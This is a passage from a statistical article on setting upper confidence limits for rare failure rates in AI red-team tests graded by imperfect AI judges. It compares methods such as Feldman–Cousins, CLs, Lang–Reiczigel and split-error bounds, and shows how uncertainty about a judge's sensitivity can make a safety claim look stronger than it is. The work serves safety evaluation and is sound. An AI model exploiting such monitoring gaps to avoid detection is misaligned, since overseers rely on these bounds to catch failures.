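For higher counts, they sum over the numbers of background events that are still possible and then apply the likelihood-ratio ordering to these conditional probabilities. For one event and an expected background of three, the limit rises from 1.88 to 2.94. For zero events, the limit is about 2.4 whatever the expected background, because observing no events means there were no background events.

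Conrad and colleagues found that conditioning also removed the fall with uncertain efficiency. The table compares the three methods for six expected false alarms.

| Hits | Method | σ = 0 | σ = 20% | σ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both halves averaged | 1.56 | 1.53 | 1.45 |
| 2 | Hill | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| 2 | Conditioning | 3.15 | 3.35 | 4.00 |
| 4 | Both halves averaged | 2.82 | 3.16 | 3.35 |
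| 4 | Hill | 2.82 | 3.24 | 3.67 |
| 4 | Conditioning | 4.30 | 4.60 | 5.35 |

The conditioned limit rises for much the same reason as a one-sided limit does. At s = 3.15 with a known sensitivity, the conditional probability of two or fewer hits is 8.9%, so these low counts make up nearly all of the excluded 10%. They become more likely at the same s when the sensitivity is less certain, so the limit must rise.

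The most visible drawback of conditioning is a larger limit, which doubles for two hits. A real experiment suggests that the larger limits are more realistic. The KARMEN 2 neutrino experiment expected 2.88 background events in its first data and saw none. The Feldman–Cousins limit was 1.08 and the conditioned limit was 2.42. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* reports that KARMEN later had four times as much data, with 11 events and an expected background of 12.3, and that the constraints were nearly identical to the first ones. The additional data made so little difference because the first limit had owed so much to luck.

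Conditioning also gives up ordinary coverage. The conditional probabilities refer only to repetitions in which the background is no larger than the observed count, which the evaluator learns only after the test. *A Comment on the Roe-Woodroofe Construction of Poisson Confidence Intervals* restores coverage by keeping one boundary of the construction and adjusting the other. Conditioning also fails for some continuous measurements. In *Setting Confidence Belts*, Roe and Woodroofe describe an objection from Cousins, who applied the method to a non-negative quantity measured with Gaussian error. It excluded a true value of zero whenever the measurement was positive, which happens half the time when the true value is zero.

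### Breaking ties between counts

A different anomaly led Cousins and Highland to use averaging in 1992. It can occur with a one-sided limit and no false alarms, when a continuous measurement is added to a whole-number count.

If the sensitivity is known and the true s is 2, a clean record has a 13.5% probability. That is too high for a test with a 10% error rate to reject s = 2, so coverage at s = 2 is 100% instead of 90%.

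Now suppose every repetition includes a new measurement of the sensitivity, with a tiny Gaussian error. Clean records now differ in their sensitivity readings. One with a high reading is slightly stronger evidence against a high failure rate, because the test appears slightly more sensitive. A classical construction can therefore reject s = 2 for only the 74% of clean records with the highest readings, which brings the error rate to exactly 10%.

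Let u be the share of repetitions that would give a higher reading than the observed one. The construction rejects s when

exp(−s)·u ≤ 0.10, so the limit is s = ln(10u).

For a median reading, u is one half and the limit is ln 5 = 1.61. The size of the measurement error doesn't appear in the formula, so any error, however small, lowers the limit to this value from the ln 10 = 2.30 that applies with no error. In the running example, the failure-rate limit would fall from 2.9×10⁻⁴ to 2.0×10⁻⁴ even if only the last decimal place of the sensitivity were uncertain. A reading that only 20% of repetitions would exceed gives a limit of 0.69.

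The evaluator cannot apply this formula directly, because u depends on the true sensitivity. If she sets the true sensitivity equal to her reading, every reading is treated as the median and every clean record gives a limit of 1.61. When the true s is just above 1.61, all those limits are too low. A clean record then occurs 20% of the time, so coverage drops to 80%.

She can avoid this by rejecting an s only if the construction rejects it for every possible sensitivity. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* attributes a general rule of this kind to Kyle Cranmer and warns that it will usually cover too often. With x again the ratio of the true sensitivity to the measured one, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the limit for a clean record solves

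max over x of exp(−s·x)·Φ((x − 1)/σ) = 0.10.

| σ | 0 | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on s | 2.30 | 2.24 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 1.61 |

The sudden jump is gone, because a true sensitivity only slightly above the reading would make the reading unusually low, with u close to 1. The limit still falls as the uncertainty grows. The evaluator with 2% uncertainty would report a limit of about 2.7×10⁻⁴, and the one with 30% uncertainty would report about 2.1×10⁻⁴, so the evaluator who knows less about her judge would make the stronger safety claim. No coverage test would show anything wrong, because coverage is at least 90% for every failure rate and every sensitivity.

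### Defect or removal of excess coverage?

This can reasonably be called an improvement. Feldman and Cousins say that anyone who wants more than 90% coverage should choose a higher confidence level, not rely on the excess coverage that comes from counts being whole numbers. Breaking ties removes some of that excess, so the intervals become shorter while keeping at least the stated coverage.

The result for a median reading is also a known statistical method. With n hits, a median reading splits the probability of the observed count in half, so the limit solves

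P(fewer than n hits) + ½·P(exactly n hits) = 0.10.

This is the mid-P limit, which is 1.61, 3.27 and 4.73 for zero, one and two hits, compared with 2.30, 3.89 and 5.32 for the ordinary limit. Cousins and Wasserman attribute its good average coverage for a ratio of two Poisson means to variation in the total count between repetitions, which largely evens out the errors in each direction. That variation is absent when the sensitivity is known, and the limit has only 80% coverage when the true s is just above 1.61.

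Tegenfeldt and Conrad found a milder form of the same smoothing when they simulated the averaged Feldman–Cousins method. With a known efficiency, coverage rises and falls in a sawtooth as the true signal changes. An uncertainty of only 5% smoothed the sawtooth considerably and brought coverage closer to 90% for part of the range. Across all the uncertainties studied, up to 40%, coverage was two to four percentage points too high. A continuous nuisance parameter can therefore reduce excess coverage without causing undercoverage.

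For a safety bound, the fall is still a defect. The evaluator could also get exactly 90% coverage at s = 2 by drawing a random number after each clean record and rejecting s = 2 in 74% of cases. Few people would conclude that the failure rate is lower because of that draw. When σ is tiny, the scatter of the sensitivity readings has the same effect as the random draw and gives almost no information about how often the system fails. Cousins–Highland averaging avoids the problem because its one-sided limit for zero hits never falls below 2.30 if the mean sensitivity stays the same.

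## Interval methods from diagnostic testing and LLM judging

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is. They test a sample of people, and the test misses some infections and gives a positive result for some healthy people. Each person corresponds to a trial, an infection to a failure, and the disease's prevalence to the failure rate r. Sensitivity means the same in both fields. Epidemiologists describe false alarms by specificity, the probability that a healthy person tests negative.

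Let f be 1 minus the specificity, which is the probability that the test flags a clean trial. The probability that it flags any given trial is then

q = r·ε + (1 − r)·f.

When failures are rare, N trials produce on average N·r·ε true hits and about N·f false alarms. This matches the Poisson model for red-team counts with b = N·f, so an interval for prevalence is also an interval for a failure rate.

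### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for r gives

r = (q − f) / (ε − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. The user enters the observed share of positive results for q and the measured rates for ε and f. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when ε equals f, because the test then flags sick and healthy people equally often, so its results contain no information about prevalence. For two hits in 10,000 trials, 18 of 20 controls detected and no false alarms, the estimated failure rate is 2.2×10⁻⁴.

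Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that the correction often gives a negative prevalence and treats the accuracy of the test as certain. Negative estimates arise easily when failures are rare. If an evaluator believes that her judge wrongly flags 0.1% of clean transcripts, she expects ten false alarms in 10,000 trials. If the judge then flags nothing, her estimated failure rate is −0.11%.

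The second problem affects many of the intervals built around the estimate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* examines four of them. Three, including one based on Clopper–Pearson limits, assume that sensitivity and specificity are known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for error in both, but it relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly. In simulations, the traditional intervals contained the true prevalence far too rarely, while a Bayesian interval and a newer one by Lang and Reiczigel performed as intended.

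### Allowing for uncertain accuracy

The normal approximation adds up three sources of variance:

Var(r) ≈ [q(1 − q)/N + (1 − r)²·f(1 − f)/M₀ + r²·ε(1 − ε)/M] / (ε − f)²,

where M is the number of known failures and M₀ the number of known clean cases used as controls. The three terms in the square brackets come from the count of flagged trials, the measured false-alarm rate and the measured sensitivity. Each is zero when the corresponding observed share is 0 or 1.

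Lang and Reiczigel (2014) fixed this by adding imaginary observations before applying the formula. They add z²/2 flagged and z²/2 unflagged trials to the test, where z is a normal quantile (1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit). They also add one correct and one incorrect result to each set of controls, so 18 of 20 becomes 19 of 22. Because the estimate is a ratio, they shift the centre of the interval slightly. The formula still plugs in an estimate of the sensitivity, but none of the shares it uses can be exactly 0 or 1.

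The fully Bayesian method described earlier also works here if it averages over specificity as well as sensitivity. With uniform priors and no false alarms, it gives the same limit as before.

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) avoids the normal approximation. It constructs 99.9% confidence intervals for the share of positive tests, the sensitivity and the specificity, then inverts an exact test that allows for the unknown accuracy. Such a test usually evaluates each candidate prevalence at the least favourable sensitivity and specificity within their intervals, and counts the small chance that the intervals are wrong as part of the total error. Bounding the sensitivity in this way protects against a poor test without requiring a prior.

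### The same correction for AI judges

Lee and colleagues apply the Lang–Reiczigel interval to language models that grade other models' responses. They count a correct response as a positive, so their specificity is the judge's sensitivity to failures. In their main simulation, the judge caught 70% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejected 10% of correct ones. Each run had 1,000 judged responses and 200 human-labelled controls. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 accuracies, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies.

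They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. Coverage for six models was between 95% and 99%, and the average interval widths were 18 to 27 percentage points. These results support the method for ordinary benchmark scores, but the simulated accuracies were five percentage points apart, so the simulations included no failure rates between 0% and 5%.

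Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The evaluator chooses a tolerated failure rate r₀ and certifies the model if the judge flags a sufficiently small share of responses. At a failure rate of r₀, the expected share is q₀ = f + (ε − f)·r₀. For a 5% risk of certifying an unsafe model, the share has to be below

q₀ − 1.645·√[q₀(1 − q₀)/N + r₀²·ε(1 − ε)/M + (1 − r₀)²·f(1 − f)/M₀].

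The formula uses estimates of both error rates from a human-labelled sample, and its square-root term allows for their uncertainty. The main example has a tolerated failure rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose 25 of the 100 human-labelled responses are failures, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of clean responses. If the true failure rate were 25%, the judge would flag 30% of responses. The corrected threshold is 25% of responses flagged, which corresponds to an estimated failure rate of about 19%. With the 100 human labels alone, the estimate would have to be below 18%. The 10,000 judge labels add little because 98% of the variance comes from the human-labelled sample.

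Feng and colleagues report that the test kept false certifications at the intended level in experiments on simulated data, toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses. It certified more safe models than a test using human labels alone, but only when the judge was good enough. Prediction-powered inference usually did better. It uses judge labels to reduce the variance of an estimate from human labels, without modelling the judge's errors.

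The paper claims to guarantee the error rate in finite samples, but its theorem gives only a large-sample guarantee. The theorem bounds the risk of false certification by 5% plus terms of order 1/√N, 1/√M and 1/√M₀, with unspecified constants. With 25 labelled failures, 1/√M is 0.2, four times the intended risk.

One of their worked examples shows how a small labelled sample can mislead. A classifier was wrong on 41% of items, and the tolerated rate was 30%. Among 25 labelled items, the judge flagged all eight errors but also nine of the 17 correct answers, giving an estimated false-alarm rate of 53%. From these rates, the judge would be expected to flag 67% of items if the classifier's error rate were at the tolerated level. It flagged only 45% of the large sample, so the test certified the classifier. Overestimating the false-alarm rate makes a system look safer because the correction then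 treats some real errors as false alarms.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and both the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood. They restrict the error rates to ranges taken from the human-labelled sample, by default 75% Bayesian credible intervals. The method fits the sensitivity, as profiling does, but only within these ranges. On a dataset of toxic comments, it reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that fitted the judge separately at different levels of confidence reduced it by up to 23%, and by more than 30% on a dataset of unsafe responses.

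Those gains are in the accuracy of the estimate. The method does not produce an upper limit on the failure rate, and Shen and colleagues do not measure its coverage. They also acknowledge that their theory does not account for using the same labels for both the ranges and the fit.

### Zero or two hits

None of these experiments comes close to 10,000 trials with zero or two hits. The next table gives one-sided 95% confidence limits for that case, in units of 10⁻⁴, from the methods that can produce them. It assumes that the test detects 18 of 20 controls and that people remove all false alarms, so f is zero. For the corrected threshold, the limit is the smallest tolerated rate at which the system would pass. The last row is the split-error bound, which divides an upper limit on the flagged rate by a lower limit on the sensitivity.

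| Method | Treatment of sensitivity | Zero hits | Two hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact limit | Known to be 0.9 | 3.33 | 7.00 |
| Rogan–Gladen, normal approximation | Plugged in | 0 | 4.82 |
| Corrected threshold | Plugged in | 3.05 | 6.83 |
| Lang–Reiczigel | Plugged in after adding counts | 3.84 | 7.52 |
| Fully Bayesian | Averaged | 3.54 | 7.48 |
| Split-error bound | Bounded | 5.40 | 10.6 |

The Rogan–Gladen limit is zero because every term in its variance is zero. The flagged share is zero, so the count has no estimated variance, and the estimated failure rate is also zero, which removes the term for uncertainty about sensitivity. A single clean trial would give the same limit. With two hits the variance is no longer zero, but the limit is still 31% lower than the limit for a known sensitivity.

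Feng and colleagues' threshold does better because it calculates the variance at the tolerated rate, which is never zero. Even so, its limit for zero hits, 3.05×10⁻⁴, is below the exact limit for a known sensitivity of 0.9. At that failure rate and sensitivity, the probability of zero hits would be 6.4%, not 5%. Like profiling, the method treats a judge that detects every control as perfect. When the judge detects 20 of 20 controls, the limit is 2.71×10⁻⁴, compared with 3.44×10⁻⁴ for the Lang–Reiczigel interval.

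The Lang–Reiczigel interval adjusts for both kinds of zero, but whether its upper limit is high enough depends on the confidence level. With a known sensitivity and no hits, its limit on the expected number of true hits is about 1.21·z². At 95% confidence this is 3.27, safely above the exact 3.00. At 90% it is 1.98, below the exact 2.30. If the expected number were 1.98, a clean record would still have a probability of 14%, more than the 10% a 90% limit allows. The interval is therefore unsuitable for setting a 90% limit from a clean record.

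The source of the labels matters as much as the formula. Feng et al. and Shen et al. both label a random sample of the tested system's responses. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of containing a failure. If the sample contains no failures, Feng et al.'s formula divides by zero, and Shen et al.'s range for the sensitivity runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which is just the middle 75% of the uniform prior.

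Planted failures solve this for methods that use the labels only to measure the judge, such as Lee and colleagues' interval and Feng and colleagues' threshold. But Shen and colleagues' likelihood also includes the probability that a labelled response is a failure. If an evaluator added 20 planted failures to 100 ordinary responses, they would count in the fit as evidence that about 17% of responses fail, so she would have to remove that probability from the likelihood first.

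False alarms cause a further problem if nobody reads the flagged transcripts. Suppose the judge passes 100 of 100 clean controls. The Lang–Reiczigel adjustment turns this into 101 of 102, a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which implies about 100 false alarms in 10,000 trials. If the judge flags none of those trials, the estimated failure rate is −1.1% and the upper limit is 0.69%, 18 times the limit in the table. The absence of flags shows that the false-alarm rate must be far below 1%, but the formula estimates that rate only from the controls.

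Under the same conditions, Shen and colleagues' method can err in the other direction. If none of 100 clean responses triggers a false alarm, their 75% range for the false-alarm rate still starts at 0.13%. The fit therefore treats the first 13 flags in 10,000 trials as false alarms, so two hits give an estimated failure rate of zero. They warn that errors in the false-alarm rate matter most when failures are rare. By their formula, if one response in 1,000 is a failure, a small error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate 999 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

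For rare failures, Feng and colleagues' condition for preferring the judge to human labels alone requires a false-alarm rate below roughly the failure rate. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, the limit is about 0.01%, far below the 0.6% of the most precise judges in the earlier comparison of measured error rates. Reading every flagged transcript is therefore also close to essential under this condition for a bound on rare failures, and it takes little work when there are only a few.

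### The split-error bound

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may lose precision for rare failures or very small labelled samples, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases. The split-error bound is a simple way to use them. To get a 95% limit, the evaluator divides the 5% error equally between the count and the controls:

1. She computes a 97.5% upper limit on rε, the rate at which the test flags true failures. For zero hits in 10,000 trials, this is 3.69×10⁻⁴.
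2. She computes a 97.5% lower limit on ε. For 18 of 20 controls, this is 0.683.
3. She divides the upper limit by the lower one, which gives 5.4×10⁻⁴.

If both limits are correct, their ratio is at least rε/ε = r, so the bound can be too low only if at least one limit is wrong. Each is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the bound is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the failure rate and sensitivity are. This holds without a prior or a large sample, provided that the count and the controls follow their assumed distributions and the sensitivity is the same in both.

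The 5% error allowance has to cover errors in both the lower limit on sensitivity and the upper limit on the flagged rate. With 18 of 20 controls detected, Shen and colleagues' default range for sensitivity starts at 0.78. This is a 12.5% quantile, so about 12.5% of the posterior probability lies below it. Dividing the ordinary 95% limit on the flagged rate by 0.78 would give 3.8×10⁻⁴, but the combined error could be well above 5%.

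With fewer controls, the bound rises even if the judge detects the same share of them. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.683 has a 2.5% chance of detecting at least 18 of 20 controls, but a 12% chance of detecting at least nine of ten. Because a poor judge is more likely to score this well on a smaller set of controls, the evaluator has to allow for a lower sensitivity. The table gives 95% limits for 10,000 clean trials, again in units of 10⁻⁴.

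| Controls detected | Lower limit on sensitivity | Split-error bound | Fully Bayesian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.555 | 6.65 | 3.78 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.683 | 5.40 | 3.54 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.824 | 4.48 | 3.37 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.880 | 4.19 | 3.33 |
| Sensitivity known to be 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.10 | 3.33 |

With 18 of 20 controls detected, this protection makes the bound 62% higher than the limit for a known sensitivity of 0.9. Reserving half of the error for the controls raises the limit on the flagged rate by 23%, and using a sensitivity of 0.683 instead of 0.9 raises the bound by another 32%. The bound is also 53% higher than the fully Bayesian limit, so the evaluator would need about 15,300 clean trials to match that limit. More controls reduce the gap but never close it, because the error reserved for them no longer helps once the sensitivity is well known.

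The bound is so wide because it allows for two unlikely results at once. If the sensitivity is 0.683 and the failure rate is 5.4×10⁻⁴, a clean record has a probability of 2.5%, and detecting 18 or more of the 20 controls also has a probability of 2.5%. The probability of both is only 0.06%.

An unequal split recovers some of the loss. If the evaluator assigns 1% of the error to the controls and 4% to the count, the lower limit on sensitivity falls to 0.64, but the bound improves from 5.4×10⁻⁴ to 5.0×10⁻⁴. Assigning only 0.1% to the controls worsens the bound to 5.5×10⁻⁴. This split resembles the exact method with 99.9% intervals, because when there are no false alarms, the least favourable sensitivity in a range is always its lower end. The evaluator has to fix the split before seeing the results, since choosing the one that gives the lowest bound afterwards would invalidate the error calculation.

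Statisticians have also found a less conservative way to combine two exact limits. They replace each limit with the distribution of limits across confidence levels. For n hits, the upper limits on the expected number of flagged failures follow a gamma distribution with shape n + 1. For m of M controls, the lower limits on sensitivity follow a Beta distribution with parameters m and M − m + 1. The evaluator draws repeatedly from both distributions, divides each gamma draw by the matching Beta draw, and takes the 95th percentile of the ratios. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) draws on work of this kind and tests its intervals in simulated surveys with 60 controls for sensitivity and 300 for specificity.

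With no false alarms, this gives exactly the fully Bayesian limit with flat priors, for any number of hits. The Beta distribution here is the one the Bayesian calculation produces when it removes one detected control. An evaluator who distrusts priors can therefore reach 3.54×10⁻⁴ from confidence limits alone. The match does not prove that the limit has 95% coverage for every failure rate and sensitivity. The split-error bound guarantees that coverage, but its limit is about 50% larger.

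## Whether the falling limit appears in red-team counts

Whether an AI evaluator's upper limit falls as the judge's sensitivity becomes less certain depends mainly on whether people read the flagged transcripts. If they read every one, the usual upper limits rise instead, apart from small dips under Feldman–Cousins ordering. If the evaluator counts raw flags and expects several to be false, the fall that Hill analysed can appear in full. The upper limit on the rate of failures that the judge misses can also fall, for a different reason.

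All the cases here are calculations on invented counts, because no published AI evaluation appears to use Feldman–Cousins or Cousins–Highland intervals. Evaluators who bound rare failures often treat the judge as exact. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute Clopper–Pearson bounds on the chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. They assume that the judge's labels are correct, whether the judge is a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts 100 times each on several models and also treated the judge's labels as exact. Such limits can't fall as σ grows, because the calculation doesn't use σ, but they bound only the failures that the judge flags.

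Published results rarely give enough detail to repeat the calculations on real counts. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Almost no laboratory reports how often its procedure succeeds on a model known to have the dangerous capability.

### A clean record with confirmed hits

In the running example, the evaluator has 10,000 trials, a nominal sensitivity of 0.8 and no confirmed hits, and b is zero. The table gives 90% limits on s for two methods. Both average over a gamma distribution for the sensitivity whose mean is fixed at the nominal value.

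| σ | Averaged one-sided limit | Feldman–Cousins ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.44 |
| 10% | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 2.34 | 2.54 |
| 20% | 2.41 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 2.56 | 2.73 |
| 32.5% | 2.61 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 3.11 | 3.32 |

The one-sided limit rises steadily, as it must by the convexity argument. The Feldman–Cousins limit also rises overall but dips twice. The larger dip, from 2.54 to 2.49, lowers the bound on the failure rate from 3.18×10⁻⁴ to 3.11×10⁻⁴, a 2% reduction. No dip is larger for σ up to 50%.

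The dips occur because hits come in whole numbers. The next table gives the full acceptance region for s = 2.50 and σ = 20%.

| Hits | Probability at s = 2.50 | Probability at the best-fitting s | R | Order of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 100% | 0.092 | left out |
| 1 | 21.0% | 36.1% | 0.582 | 4 |
| 2 | 24.8% | 26.0% | 0.952 | 2 |
| 3 | 20.3% | 21.2% | 0.958 | 1 |
| 4 | 12.9% | 18.1% | 0.712 | 3 |
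| 5 | 6.8% | 16.0% | 0.425 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 14.4% | 0.215 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.2% | 13.2% | 0.095 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.5% | 12.1% | 0.037 | left out |

Counts of one to six hold 88.9% of the probability, so the region needs one more count. Seven hits rank just ahead of zero and bring the total to 90.1%, which leaves zero out and excludes s = 2.50. At a σ of 12.5%, R is 0.086 for zero hits and 0.077 for seven, so zero enters first and s = 2.50 stays in the interval. The same reordering causes Hill's falling limit, but it has little effect here. With no false alarms, zero and seven are close in rank for the last place only when s is near 2.5.

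Continuous data have no such steps. *Multiplicative scale uncertainties in the unified approach for constructing confidence intervals* (2008) applies the Feldman–Cousins approach to a histogram of background-subtracted counts with continuous errors. Its upper limits rise as the scale uncertainty increases from 3% to 30%.

The overall pattern is the same after a confirmed hit. *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches and a degeneracy index* (Pagano, 2026) gives Feldman–Cousins limits of 4.36 for one hit and 5.91 for two, assuming a known sensitivity and no false alarms. With the same gamma distribution and a σ of 20%, the limit for one hit rises to 4.63, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 5.5×10⁻⁴ to 5.8×10⁻⁴.

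The construction that ranks clean records by their sensitivity readings does produce a large fall in the upper limit for red-team counts. Reading the flags does not prevent this, because the limit falls even when there are no false alarms, so the evaluator has to choose a different method.

### Raw judge flags

False flags can outnumber real ones. When Noumi and colleagues inspected the jailbreaks that a red-teaming tool had reported, most were refusals that the tool had flagged because it matched the harmful phrase they quoted back.

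Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 trials with a judge that wrongly flags 0.2% of clean transcripts and has a nominal sensitivity of 0.8. She expects six false alarms, but the judge flags only two transcripts, and nobody reads them. Hill's example has the same expected and observed counts, so dividing the published limits on s by N·ε = 2,400 gives limits on the failure rate. The table lists these limits at 90% confidence, in units of 10⁻⁴, along with those from another method, CLs.

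| Method | σ = 0 | σ = 20% | σ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman–Cousins, both halves averaged | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Hill's ordering | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conditioning on the observed count | 13.1 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| CLs, averaged over the sensitivity | 12.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The 7% fall therefore appears in a plausible red-team test. Hill's ordering removes the fall but starts from the same low value.

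CLs is common in particle physics. Pagano describes it as a way to avoid excluding signals that an experiment could hardly detect, at the price of some excess coverage. It divides the probability of n or fewer hits at the candidate rate by the probability of n or fewer from false alarms alone:

P(n or fewer | s + b) / P(n or fewer | b) = 0.10.

In this example, false alarms alone would produce two or fewer flags 6.2% of the time. The method divides the probability of two or fewer flags at each candidate rate by this 6.2% and excludes the rate only if the result is below 10%, which puts the upper limit at s = 3.01. Without the division, the one-sided test would exclude every rate, including zero, because 6.2% is already below 10%.

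Uncertainty about the sensitivity cannot lower the CLs limit if the observed count n is at or below b and the mean sensitivity stays fixed. The denominator is computed with no true hits, so it doesn't depend on the sensitivity. The numerator is a convex function of the expected count wherever that count exceeds n. The expected count, b + s·x, is never below b and therefore never below n, so the numerator is convex at every sensitivity. By Jensen's inequality, averaging over the sensitivity can only raise the numerator, and the evaluator has to increase s to bring the ratio back to 0.10.

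If the judge flags nothing, no false alarms occurred, but including the expected number, b, in a Feldman–Cousins calculation would still lower the evaluator's limit. For 10,000 clean trials and a sensitivity of 0.8, expecting three false alarms instead of none would lower the bound from 3.05×10⁻⁴ to 1.35×10⁻⁴. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* gives a limit on s of 0.98 when five background events are expected and none are observed, although the average limit for such an experiment would be 5.18 if there were no signal. With CLs, the limit on s for zero flags is 2.30 for any value of b.

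### After people read the flags

Reading two transcripts takes a few minutes and removes most of the problem. The next table lists the averaged one-sided limits for each possible finding, again in units of 10⁻⁴ and with a gamma distribution for the sensitivity.

| Reviewers' finding | σ = 0 | σ = 20% | σ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flags false | 9.6 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| One real, one false | 16.2 | 17.2 | 20.5 |
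| Both real | 22.2 | 23.7 | 28.8 |

All these limits rise with σ, and all are higher than the Feldman–Cousins limit for the unread flags. Even finding that both flags are false raises the limit, from 6.5×10⁻⁴ to 9.6×10⁻⁴. The lower figure came from an unusually small number of false alarms, which is not evidence of how often the system fails. Once people have identified the false alarms, their number no longer affects the limit.

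If reviewers wrongly confirm a false alarm, the count goes up and the limit is too high, which is safe. The dangerous mistake is dismissing real failures, because the test is then less sensitive than the evaluator thinks and the limit is too low. If reviewers dismiss one real failure in ten, the combined sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the limit for two dismissed flags rises from 9.6×10⁻⁴ to 10.7×10⁻⁴. The evaluator can measure this error by mixing planted failures that the judge has flagged into the reviewers' queue. The uncertainty in the reviewers' detection rate then adds to σ, as it does for any other stage of the test.

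A second AI judge is a weaker substitute for a human reviewer. In the two-judge chain that Noumi and colleagues describe, the second judge still lets one false alarm in ten through. In the 3,000-trial test, such a judge would reduce b from 6 to 0.6.

The evaluator does not have to subtract those remaining false alarms. If she sets b to zero and treats every remaining flag as real, her one-sided limit can only be higher than it would be with the correct b. She could do the same with the two unread flags and report 22.2×10⁻⁴. That limit is loose, but she doesn't need to know the false-alarm rate to compute it.

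### An uncertain false-alarm rate

An evaluator who subtracts false alarms needs a good estimate of their rate. If she checks the judge on 1,000 clean transcripts and finds two false alarms, her estimate of 0.2% has a relative uncertainty of about 70%. To reduce that to 20%, she would need about 25 false alarms, and so about 12,500 clean transcripts.

Conrad and colleagues found that uncertainty in the background matters little when the background is small. With two events observed and two expected from background, a 40% uncertainty in the background raised their upper limit only from 3.90 to 3.95. With six expected, the effect was much larger. In the 3,000-trial test, their results correspond to a rise in the limit from 6.5×10⁻⁴ to 11.0×10⁻⁴ for two flags, and from 11.9×10⁻⁴ to 19.2×10⁻⁴ for four. These figures assume a known sensitivity. If the sensitivity and the background were both uncertain,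 the rise for two flags would probably hide the much smaller 7% fall.

The estimate can also be wrong by more than its stated uncertainty, because the clean transcripts may differ from those in the test. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) raises this problem for a comparison of AI systems in which the scorer's error rates were measured on one set of 288 items and applied to another set of 300. It points out that more calibration data would narrow the interval but would not show that the error rates hold for the second set. In the 3,000-trial test, if the true false-alarm rate were 0.05% instead of 0.2%, the correct b would be 1.5, and the CLs limit for a known sensitivity would be 17.2×10⁻⁴ instead of 12.5×10⁻⁴.

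### The rate of unseen failures

For a system that ships with its judge, the evaluator may want to bound only the unseen rate, u = r(1 − ε). In terms of u, the expected number of hits is

N·r·ε = N·u·ε/(1 − ε),

so ε/(1 − ε) takes the place of the sensitivity. For small errors, its relative uncertainty is σ/(1 − ε). With 18 of 20 controls detected, the mean sensitivity is 0.86 and σ is 8.3%, but the relative uncertainty of ε/(1 − ε) is about 61%. A Gaussian that wide, without a cut-off at zero, would give no upper limit at all.

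This is because, if the true sensitivity is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the judge catches only a ninth fewer failures but misses twice as many.

The table gives 95% limits, in units of 10⁻⁵, on the unseen rate after 10,000 trials without a hit. The split-error bound multiplies the 97.5% upper limit on the flagged rate by (1 − ε)/ε, with ε set to its 97.5% lower limit.

| Controls detected | Observed share taken as exact | Fully Bayesian | Split-error bound |
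|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 17 |
| 90 of 100 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 2.1 | 7.5 |

When 18 of 20 controls are detected, the split-error bound on the unseen rate is five times the limit that treats the sensitivity as exactly 0.9. For the total failure rate, allowing for the same uncertainty raises the limit by only 62%. Going from 20 to 100 controls with the same share detected cuts the split-error bound on the unseen rate by more than half, but cuts the bound on the total rate by only 17%.

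In the last row, the judge catches every control. Taking its sensitivity as exactly 1 implies that it misses nothing, so the limit on unseen failures is zero. Some ways of allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity don't prevent this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a judge's results by repeatedly redrawing its sensitivity from a binomial distribution around the observed value, 61 of 70. That works for 61 of 70, but if the observed value were 20 of 20, every redraw would also be 20 of 20. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* instead draws from a Beta posterior, which leaves some uncertainty even when the observed sensitivity is 1.

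Averaging can also make the limit on the unseen rate fall. The convexity argument needs the mean of ε/(1 − ε) to stay fixed, and fixing the mean of ε does not ensure that. Suppose one evaluator knows that her judge's sensitivity is 0.9. Another gives her judge a 95% chance of a sensitivity of 0.947 and a 5% chance of catching nothing, which also makes the mean 0.9. The second evaluator's σ is 23%. After 10,000 clean trials, their averaged one-sided 90% limits are:

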